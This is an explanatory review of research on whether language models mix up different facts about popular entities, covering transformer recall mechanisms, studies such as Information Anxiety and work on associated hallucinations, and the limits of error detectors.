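# Do language models mix up related facts about well-known entities?

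## How does a language model recall a fact, and in what ways can it go wrong?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can later reproduce those facts without consulting a document. One suspected kind of mistake is *relation confusion*, in which the model answers with a fact that is true of the person or thing but belongs to a different question. For example, a model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace may answer Chicago, where his political career began, instead of Honolulu. One hypothesis is that such errors are more common for entities with high *popularity*, meaning those that people often mention or look up, because the model has learned more facts about them that could interfere with each other.

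Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), where the object is the answer. For example, Ridley Scott directed the 1982 film *Blade Runner*, Michael Deeley produced it, and Hampton Fancher and David Peoples wrote the screenplay. A model that has learned these facts holds the triples (*Blade Runner*, director, Ridley Scott), (*Blade Runner*, producer, Michael Deeley) and one for each screenwriter. When the model is asked who produced the film, Scott, Fancher and Peoples are *competing answers*, meaning objects of other facts about the same subject.

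### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so that the prompt "Blade Runner's producer was" might come to five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer adds to each vector and leaves the rest of it in place. The running total at one token's position is the *residual stream*, and for layer $\ell$ the sum is

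$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to each earlier position, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors to the residual stream. The vector at "Runner" can therefore include information from "Blade" but not from "producer", which comes later in the prompt.

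The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a *neuron*. A neuron becomes active when the incoming vector matches a particular pattern, and it then adds its own vector to the stream. This resembles looking up a value by its key, which is why many researchers think facts are stored in MLPs. Many facts may have to share the same neurons, which is called superposition.

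After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities. If "Michael" has the highest logit, the model starts to write "Michael Deeley". The *margin* is the gap between the right answer's logit and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, perhaps "Ridley".

Researchers study this process with a few standard tools. The *logit lens* applies the final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens that vector already makes most likely. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to see what the model can no longer do. *Activation patching* copies an internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If a vector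 copied from "The Eiffel Tower is in" changes the answer to Paris, that vector carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

Activation patching can detect different things depending on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest a pair about the Colosseum, one that calls for its city and one that calls for its country. The landmark stays fixed, so any effect must come from the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. They also warn that when an experimenter disables the usual components, backup components sometimes take over, making the disabled ones look less important than they are.

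### Recall in three steps

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 fill-in-the-blank facts each, using only facts that the model completed correctly. Then they blocked attention between chosen positions, or zeroed out chosen components, and observed how the answer changed.

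In the early layers, MLPs *enrich* the subject by adding many of its attributes to the residual stream at its last token, "Runner" in the film example. For the subject Iron Man, the logit lens on GPT-2 produced tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens at this position matched distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing a run of early MLP layers reduced that share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so the later word "producer" cannot affect the vector at "Runner". The same vector is therefore used whatever the question, and may well contain traces of Scott and Fancher alongside those of Deeley.

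The middle layers carry information to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. Information about the relation arrives first, and information about the subject arrives some layers later. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent.

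Later attention heads then *extract* the object, using the last token's vector, which by now reflects the relation, to query the enriched subject. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer, compared with 31 per cent for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when the subject's vector was read with the logit lens, so the heads do a good deal of selecting, which can go wrong. The logit lens is only an approximation and is least reliable in early layers. The experiments also excluded every wrong completion, so they could show where errors might enter but not how often they do.

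A narrower 2023 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team fits this account. It examined how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The model's first two layers combined the tokens of a name, the next five MLP layers looked up the athlete, and a few later attention heads read out the sport. A name without a question triggered most of the lookup.

Work on newer models has kept the outline and complicated the details:

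- **Order.** Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, patched four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. On a prompt about France's capital, copying in the last token's state from a prompt about France's language produced "French". Copying the state from a prompt about Japan's capital produced "Tokyo", but this began to work reliably only 10 to 16 layers later. The country had been available at its own token from the earliest layers.
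- **Location.** Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that could enrich a subject enough for one fact. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and about 80 per cent had a second set that also worked. No single layer holds the fact about Deeley, if these results carry over to films.
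- **Architecture.** In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs mattered most for GPT-type models, whereas Qwen-type models relied more on attention.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still treat the three-part picture as standard, but revise it to say that several mechanisms add up to the final answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) treats recall as a choice among competing facts, using prompts in which the date determines which object is valid. All of these experiments used short artificial prompts and open models, most of them small.

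### Four kinds of wrong answer

Suppose a model gets the producer of *Blade Runner* wrong. The answers in this table are invented illustrations.

| Kind of error | Answer given | Where the answer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject, wrong relation | Ridley Scott | Directed *Blade Runner* |
| Right relation, wrong subject | Gordon Carroll | Produced *Alien*, another Scott film |
| Frequent answer of the right type | Jerry Bruckheimer | A famous producer, and a fair bet for many films |
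| Unrelated guess | Rotterdam | Nowhere |

Only the first row is relation confusion. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) makes a similar distinction between the first two rows. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", it uses one set of other facts about Bryant (NBA, Lakers) and one set of other sports (tennis, golf). Members of both sets scored highly in Pythia 2.8B even on facts the model could recall, partly because some attention heads extract attributes other than the one requested.

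A model can make the third kind of error without knowing anything about the subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) noticed that models often give the dominant answer when a relation has few possible objects, such as "red" for questions about colour. An experimenter has to look at the model's answers to many questions to distinguish this error from a mix-up with another specific subject.

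Some real errors are hard to classify. Scott was also a producer of *Thelma & Louise*, so "Ridley Scott" could come from the director relation or from a loose association with producing. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) contrast Obama and Chicago with Brenda Johnston, a little-known person whom a model might place in Portland because it has no information about her. They class the Portland answer as unconnected to the subject, but Portland is a city, so the answer is of the right type. They also count "studied in Chicago" as correct for Obama, although he taught there and studied elsewhere.

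Another way to sort errors is by the step that failed. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) checked whether the true object reached the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If it never did, they attributed the error to enrichment; these subjects tended to be obscure and the answers were often nonsensical. If it did, they attributed the error to extraction, which accounted for 78 per cent of errors in Llama-2, 70 per cent in Pythia and 33 per cent in GPT-J. These shares don't measure how often models confuse relations, because the cut-off is generous (320 tokens for Llama-2) and extraction failures include other kinds of error. Asked who produced a film, a model may name the film's director, which confuses relations, or another film's producer, which does not.

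### Measuring popularity

Much of the work on popularity uses PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 relations. Mallen and colleagues built it by putting triples from the Wikidata knowledge base into templates such as "Who was the producer of [subject]?" The relations include director, producer and screenwriter, so PopQA is well suited to checking whether models confuse them.

However, its scoring can be misleading. For the 1998 film *The Faculty*, the accepted producer is Robert Rodriguez, who also directed it, so a model that confused producer with director would still be marked correct. GPT-3, given a retrieved passage, named only Elizabeth Avellan and was marked wrong, although she did produce the film.

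PopQA measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Counting mentions in the training text would be more direct, but it takes a lot of computation, names are hard to match reliably, and many developers do not release their data. Page views are easier to obtain. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models gave to an entity's name, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

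The OLMo models' training data is public, so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could count mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens and compare the counts directly with page views. The average correlation was 0.76, but it fell to 0.10 among the rarest entities and 0.41 among the most frequent. For frequent works of art, the category nearest to films, it was 0.16. The sample included only the two extremes, which inflates the overall correlation and makes the correlations within each group look weaker. Page views can distinguish a famous film from a forgotten one, but they are a poor guide to which of two famous films appears more often in a model's training data. A smaller comparison in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), using about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia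 text, found a correlation of 0.35.

The mismatch has ordinary causes. Page views record what readers look up, while text counts record what writers mention. Interest can also surge after a model's training data ends. Some names are ambiguous. For example, "Blade Runner" in a news story may mean the film, its sequel or the sprinter Oscar Pistorius.

Other studies measure popularity differently. *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages the page views of a fact's subject and object. *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts an entity's statements in Wikidata. By that measure, GPT-5.4 recalled 24 per cent of the facts about the least popular group and 39 per cent about the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10 per cent for both.

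All these measures apply to entities, but facts about the same entity can differ greatly in how often they appear in text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that mention a fact's subject and object together, such as Dante and Florence for Dante's birthplace. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent to over 55 per cent as the count rose from 10 to 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the higher accuracy, they retrained a smaller model without them, and its accuracy on well-documented questions dropped sharply. When subject and object shared fewer than five documents, the number of mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. A test that sorts questions by page views treats the director and the producer of *Blade Runner* as equally familiar facts,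 although the director probably appears beside the title far more often.

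## What is the direct evidence that popular entities cause relation confusion?

*Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (Prasoon Bajpai, Sarah Masud and Tanmoy Chakraborty, November 2024) is the only study that directly claims models have trouble separating facts from different relations when the subject is very popular. Its evidence comes from the models' internal activations. The researchers did not sort wrong answers by type, so the study gives no rate of relation confusion for popular or rare entities.

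Bajpai and colleagues use "information anxiety" to mean a strain on the mechanisms of recall. They took the idea from research on language learners, which they interpret as evidence that people can do worse on tasks that seem easy. They looked for something similar in five of Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023: base and chat versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a base version with 70 billion. They took all their questions from PopQA and counted a question as popular if the average page views of its subject and object were high.

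### Comparing questions across relations

The experiment closest to testing relation confusion compared how a model processes questions about different relations. Bajpai and colleagues sorted PopQA by popularity and divided it into five batches of 2,000 questions. Only seven of the 16 relations had at least 50 questions in every batch: place of birth, genre, producer, director, screenwriter, composer and author. They took 50 questions for each of these relations from each batch, which kept popularity roughly equal across relations. Each prompt began with 16 solved examples from the same relation, so a question about a film's producer came after 16 other producer questions with their answers.

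They recorded the *up-projection* in each layer's MLP, a vector with one number per neuron, while the model processed each question. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. To compare producer with director, for example, they paired producer questions with director questions from the same batch and averaged the similarities. This gave one score per layer for each pair of relations.

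In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, the scores started high, fell through the middle layers and rose again near the end. For every pair of relations, questions about popular entities scored higher than questions about rare ones in almost all layers, and the smaller models showed a similar pattern. Questions about any two of producer, director, screenwriter, composer and author resembled each other more than they resembled questions about genre or birthplace. The scores appear only as heat maps, with no number for the size of the popularity gap.

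Bajpai and colleagues tested the gap at layer 78 with a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two groups' means without assuming equal variances, and got p = 0.097. If popularity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in ten. They accepted the result at a 10 per cent threshold, but it is not significant at the usual 5 per cent. A two-sided test, which also counts gaps in the opposite direction, would give about 0.19.

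Even that p-value is hard to interpret. Seven relations make 21 pairs, and each relation belongs to six of them, so an unusual set of 50 director questions would shift six scores at once. Welch's test assumes the scores are independent, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. It also doesn't match each relation pair's score on popular questions with the same pair's score on rare questions. Because the popular score was nearly always higher, a paired test might have produced a smaller p-value. Repeatedly resampling the questions would deal with both problems.

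The choice of layer 78 is also questionable. In the same study, the 70-billion-parameter model's predictions approached the right answer at around layers 30 to 40. By layer 78, the model was preparing its output, and the scores for all pairs of relations had risen again.

### From similar activations to confused answers

Even a larger difference would not show that the model confuses relations, because most of the comparisons involved different subjects. Two sets of 50 questions make 2,500 pairs, and if no subject appears twice within a set, at most 50 of those pairs, or 2 per cent, can concern the same film. A typical comparison would be between a question about the producer of *Blade Runner* and a question about the director of another film, whereas relation confusion concerns two facts about the same film. A model could process questions about different films in similar ways and still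 never confuse the producer of *Blade Runner*, Michael Deeley, with its director, Ridley Scott.

The up-projections also come from too early a point in the MLP to show which facts the model retrieved. Llama-2's MLPs have an extra part called a *gate*:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(y) = \frac{y}{1+e^{-y}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{up}}\,x$ is the up-projection and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, so each neuron's up-projection is multiplied by its gate value. A neuron with a gate value near zero adds almost nothing to the output. Suppose an MLP has two neurons, and two questions both produce the up-projection (1, 1). If the gate values are (1, 0) for one question and (0, 1) for the other, the questions use different neurons. Their similarity is 1 before the gate and 0 after it. Bajpai and colleagues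 describe their scores as the similarity of "facts retrieved", but the scores cannot show whether two questions activated the same neurons.

The wording of the questions could explain the cluster. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the PopQA templates for the five clustered relations all begin with "Who was the" or "Who is the" and ask for a person. The templates for the other two relations ask for a city and a genre. The 16 solved examples make the prompts even more similar, because producer and director prompts both consist largely of film titles followed by people's names.

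Popular and rare questions use the same templates, so wording alone cannot explain the popularity gap. However, famous titles may resemble each other in other ways, such as containing more common English words, while obscure names may break into unusual tokens. A useful control would be to measure the similarity between two questions from the same relation. If popular director questions also resemble each other more than rare ones do, the gap has little to do with mixing up relations.

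Some of the similarity between these representations may be correct, because people in the film industry often move between roles such as directing and producing. For example, Lazar Ristovski directed, wrote, produced and starred in *The White Suit* (1999), so three of the clustered relations have the same answer for that film.

Another problem is that the popularity measure includes the object, although the claim is only about popular subjects. Suppose a question asks where an obscure poet was born, and the poet's page gets 100 views a month while the city's gets 500,000. The average is 250,050, so the question counts as popular although hardly anyone looks up the poet. Famous objects can also attract wrong answers when the subject isn't popular. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed while changing the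 popularity of the wrong options, and accuracy changed substantially. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40 to 70 per cent of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one.

The comparison shows only that, in Llama-2, popular questions from different relations tend to produce more similar up-projections than rare questions do, a pattern that recurs across model sizes. Interference between stored facts could cause this, but so could a general resemblance between popular questions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask the model for several facts about the same subject and check which wrong answers it gives.

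### Attention to the question

Bajpai and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave to the important words in a question ("capital" and "Ireland" in "What is the capital of Ireland?"). For each important token, they averaged the attention weight across all heads in a layer, then kept the highest average. They did this for the 50 most popular and 50 least popular questions in each relation, using ten phrasings of each. Popular questions had lower scores, so the researchers suggested that models overlook essential parts of these questions.

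The highest average in this score could belong to either the entity or the relation word, and the difference matters for relation confusion. A model that neglects "capital" might answer with some other fact about Ireland, while one that neglects "Ireland" might name another country's capital. Obscure names may also split into more tokens, which gives the maximum more chances to be high. Attention weights cannot be negative, but for two relations in the 70-billion-parameter model, a placeholder value of −1 from the code affected the scores in the final layers.

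Other evidence from Llama-2 makes the interpretation less likely. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on more than 40,000 prompts. On one set of questions, about basketball players' birth years, the models were more accurate for famous players and when attention carried more information from the player's name to the end of the prompt. A simple statistical model could predict a player's popularity from the attention weights, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, though this alone does not show whether famous names received more or less attention.

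The two studies measured attention differently. When relating attention to accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the size of the vector that attention moved, which depends on both the attention weight and the content at the name's position. A famous name could receive a small weight and still contribute a large vector, so a low weight alone is weak evidence that the model made little use of the name.

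### Sensitivity to paraphrase

Bajpai and colleagues also used the ten phrasings to check how stable the answers were. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the accepted answers and calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the ten phrasings. For screenwriter questions, the standard deviation rose with popularity in all four smaller models. They took this as a sign that popular questions make models more sensitive to wording.

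Low accuracy on rare entities could produce the same pattern. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, and a share $q$ of the ten answers is correct, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The standard deviation is 0 when every answer is wrong, 0.3 when one in ten is correct and 0.5 when half are. A model that gives ten different wrong screenwriters for an obscure film therefore looks stable. Partial credit does not remove the problem, because the standard deviation still cannot exceed $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for an average score of $q$. Low accuracy on rare entities was common in models of that period. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, even GPT-3 answered only 19 per cent of PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions correctly, and that figure includes relations with answers that are easy to guess.

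Activations gave a second measure of sensitivity. In the middle layers, the up-projections for different phrasings of a question were less similar when the question was popular. This result does not depend on accuracy in the same way, but it does depend on the phrasings having the same meaning, and several of them do not:

- **Capital.** One version asks for the "primary city" and another for an urban centre with "a central role". For Australia, those could reasonably mean Sydney, whereas the capital is Canberra.
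- **Sport.** One version asks which "recreational sport" a person enjoys. For Michael Jordan, golf would be a good answer.
- **Genre.** The alternatives include asking what "group" or "domain" the subject belongs to, which may not call for a genre at all.

A model sensitive to these differences should produce different activations, and sometimes different answers. The effect could be stronger for famous subjects, because the model is more likely to have learned both facts. It may have learned that Jordan played basketball and enjoys golf, but have learned only one sport for a minor player. Some answers that look like confusion would then be correct answers to a different question.

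Sensitivity to wording is not specific to popular entities or to Llama-2. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested earlier models with 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations. All the models were inconsistent, to a degree that varied widely between relations.

Newer models appear more robust. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They worded each question two ways, once close to the source text and once in more natural language, and discarded facts whose questions were ambiguous. The change in wording had no significant effect across 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall performance, so some facts could have become easier and others harder without changing the result.

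Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored a fact by asking it to complete or answer questions about the original passage. They then counted the fact as recalled only if the model was usually right on all four of a set of questions, two asking for the object and two asking for the subject. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro without extended reasoning was more reliable on popular facts. It recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored facts from the most popular fifth of pages, compared with 63.3 per cent from the least popular fifth. The questions asking for the subject may account for part of the difference, since models generally found it harder to name the subject from the object.

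### Early convergence on the answer

In their remaining experiment, Bajpai and colleagues used the logit lens to follow a model's prediction from layer to layer. They compared the probabilities at each layer with an ideal prediction that gives the first token of the right answer, $a$, a probability of 1. Their measure of distance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case reduces to

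$$D(\tilde{p}\,\|\,p^{\ell}) = -\log p^{\ell}(a),$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the ideal prediction and $p^{\ell}$ is the one at layer $\ell$. The distance therefore depends only on how probable the right answer is at that layer. It fell sooner for popular questions. In the 7-billion-parameter models, predictions approached the right answer at around layers 10 to 15 of 32.

Bajpai and colleagues suggest that popular questions receive less processing and so risk "underdeveloped" predictions. But a standard transformer runs every layer for every question, even if the answer is already clear halfway through. A simpler explanation is that the model knows more of the popular answers. The batches were not restricted to questions the model answered correctly, and the right answer to a question about an obscure film may not become probable at any layer. Relation confusion would also not predict early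 movement towards the correct answer, unless a competing answer later overtakes it.

The right answer usually became less probable again in the last few layers, which hints at such a reversal. But this happened at most levels of popularity, and the study does not report which tokens gained probability. If the probability of "Ridley" had risen as that of "Michael" fell on questions about the producer of *Blade Runner*, that would have been real evidence of competition between relations.

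Logit lens readings are also uncertain. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a more reliable version with a separately trained adjustment for each layer. In four models, including Llama-2 7B, the early layers mostly favoured very common tokens, and later layers replaced about 60 to 80 per cent of the early top predictions. The formula in *Information Anxiety* also uses the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, but Llama-2 has a separate matrix for its output. If the code follows the formula, the paper's readings of the middle layers are even less reliable.

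### Replications and newer evidence

The abstract of *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* reports that answers become less accurate across paraphrases as popularity rises, but the study also found that models gave the right answer a higher final probability on questions about popular entities. The study appears to have had no replication or direct follow-up as of December 2026, and the Llama-2 models it tested are now more than three years old.

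Tests of newer models have not found a general loss of accuracy for popular entities. *Beyond Questions* measured precision, the share of a model's stated facts that were correct, for 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity. From the least to the most popular group, precision rose from 76 to 79 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 51 to 63 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 51 to 54 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Relation confusion could still be more common for popular entities if other kinds of error were rarer. Overall accuracy cannot rule that out, so researchers need to sort the mistakes by type, as Cheang and colleagues did for subjects at different levels of popularity.

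## Do wrong answers about popular entities come from their other facts?

A model's wrong answers about an entity are more likely to depend on what it has learned about that entity when the entity is popular than when it is obscure. The main evidence comes from a study Cheang and colleagues first posted in October 2025. They did not check whether the wrong answers were true of the same entity under another relation, so their study does not measure relation confusion itself.

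### Sorting errors by dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, each giving a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, complete it. They left out relations such as location, where a city and a country could both be right, so Obama's birthplace illustrates their idea but is not in their data. Relation confusion here would mean, for example, naming someone's mother instead of their spouse, or giving a date of death as a date of birth.

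To find out how much each wrong answer depended on the subject, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens. The more a prediction depends on the subject, the more this should change it. They measured the change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ is the model's normal set of probabilities for the next token and $Q$ is the set after blocking, the divergence is

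$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}$. The result is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when the two sets have no likely token in common. Suppose a model gives "Michelle" a probability of 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1, and blocking reverses the two numbers. The divergence is then about 0.53.

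An error counted as an *associated hallucination* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as an *unassociated hallucination* otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers (29 per cent), 1,406 associated hallucinations (11 per cent) and 7,381 unassociated ones (60 per cent). Mistral's counts were similar, at 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655 respectively.

An associated hallucination need not come from another fact about the subject. A model that has no information about a person with a Japanese name may still give a Japanese name for the person's father, and that answer would change if the model could not use the person's name. The answer could also come from facts about a different person with a similar name.

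Some relation confusion could also be in the unassociated group, because the threshold is high. Even a correct answer would fail the test if it depended on the subject less than the average correct answer does. An error that depends moderately on the subject therefore counts as unassociated. For both reasons, the share of associated hallucinations is neither a rate of relation confusion nor an upper limit on it.

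### How popularity changes the mix of errors

Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows Llama's answers for the most-viewed and least-viewed groups. The last two rows are derived from the first three.

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
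| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |
| All errors | 95% | 48% |
| Associated share of errors | about 1% | about 29% |

Llama made half as many errors about the most popular subjects, but a much larger share of those errors depended on the subject. The drop in unassociated errors explains only part of this increase. If unassociated errors had fallen to 34 per cent of answers while associated hallucinations stayed at 1 per cent, the share of errors that were associated hallucinations would have risen to only about 3 per cent.

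However, correct answers also became more common. The most popular group had about one associated hallucination for every four correct answers, compared with about one for every five in the least popular group. The second ratio is very uncertain because of rounding, and could be anywhere from one for every three to one for every eleven. Llama's associated hallucinations and correct answers also came from about equally popular subjects, so popularity was almost useless for telling them apart.

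Under the interference hypothesis, extra facts about a subject get in each other's way, so associated hallucinations should become more common relative to correct answers as the subject's popularity rises. The data show no clear sign of this. A simpler explanation is that Llama has learned something about popular people and little or nothing about obscure ones, so both its right and wrong answers depend more on the subject when the subject is popular.

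### Comparing wrong answers with the truth

*Popular but Wrong*, first posted in May 2025, examined which entities models name when they answer incorrectly. The study used questions about the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. It measured an entity's popularity by how many Wikipedia language editions cover it, and how strongly a subject and an answer are linked by how many Wikipedia documents mention both.

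Wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were often more popular than the right answer, and 20 to 40 per cent of them shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. *Popular but Wrong* suggests that a model might name a film's producer instead of its director for this reason, but gives this only as an illustration and does not count such cases. The 20 to 40 per cent could include other kinds of error. It could also miss some mix-ups of this kind, because a producer may share fewer documents with the film than the director does.

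The five open models in the study, from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, produced far fewer such answers about films (about 5 to 10 per cent) and songs (9 to 16 per cent) than about players' birthplaces (33 to 47 per cent). For four of the five models, at least half of the wrong directors shared no Wikipedia document with the film. A film's producer and screenwriter normally appear in its own article, so these wrong directors were probably not competing answers. The main doubt is that the study also recorded zero shared documents for any name it could not match.

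ChatGPT's errors about films look different. It named the right director 94 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the people it named shared a median of two documents with the film and had articles in a median of only five language editions, compared with 21 for the true directors. The people named in error were obscure but often connected to the film, as one would expect if ChatGPT sometimes named another crew member. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because they spelled the director's name differently, since the scoring only accepted answers that contained the listed name.

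The birthplace errors look more like guesses. ChatGPT gave the correct birthplace for only 35 per cent of players, and its wrong answers mostly repeated the same cities, with only 13 per cent distinct, compared with 79 per cent for films. The median wrong city had articles in 186 language editions, against 75 for the true birthplace. Some wrong answers may be cities where the player once played, which would be relation confusion, but a large city is also a reasonable guess for many players.

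One result in *Popular but Wrong* seems to support interference. Among subjects that shared a similar number of documents with the right answer, models were more accurate when that number was high relative to the subject's overall popularity. This could mean that a film's director is easier to recall when there is less other information about the film. But when the study used partial correlations to hold the number of shared documents and the answer's popularity fixed, accuracy was equal or higher for more popular subjects in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The two results may conflict because the groups in the first comparison were too broad, so that the films with higher accuracy also shared more documents with their directors.

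### Why these errors are hard to catch

Many researchers have tried to detect wrong answers from a model's internal states. Cheang and colleagues tested several such methods on each type of error separately. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

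| Signal | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

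A second set of Mistral figures in the paper differs by up to about 0.08 but shows the same gap. Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether its answers agreed gave about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

The internal vectors suggest a reason. In layer 25 of Llama's 32 layers, the last-token vectors for different unassociated errors were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The average was about 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers, and the vectors for these two groups overlapped almost completely. A detector can learn the pattern of "no information about this person" that unassociated errors share, but associated errors have no obvious pattern of their own. Information also flowed from the subject about as strongly for associated errors as for correct answers, which limits the finding by Yuksekgonul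 and colleagues that a stronger flow goes with higher accuracy.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the researchers defined the groups. Blocking attention tends to change the output most when the model was already confident, so the threshold is more likely to select confident errors, which a detector based on probability will miss. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their attention results, but point out that changing the vectors at the subject and the last token, which they did not use for labelling, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

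A detector with these scores would raise many false alarms. At a middle threshold, one detector caught 60 per cent of associated errors but also flagged 32 per cent of correct answers. If those rates held for Llama's most popular subjects, the detector would catch about 8 of these errors and raise about 17 false alarms per 100 questions.

Training a model to refuse had similar limits. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then refused 82 per cent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it also refused 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on questions that had led to associated errors instead raised the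 refusal rate for such questions to only 33 per cent.

Other work reports more success at detecting errors in general. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used less than 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each of six open models to predict whether answers to trivia questions were wrong. The predictions were 70 to 84 per cent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They did not separate associated from unassociated errors, and a detector can do well overall by catching mainly unassociated ones. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more willing to accept false premises and give in to mistaken corrections. The neurons may therefore reflect a tendency to answer without good grounds, which seems closer to an unassociated guess than to a mix-up between two learned facts.

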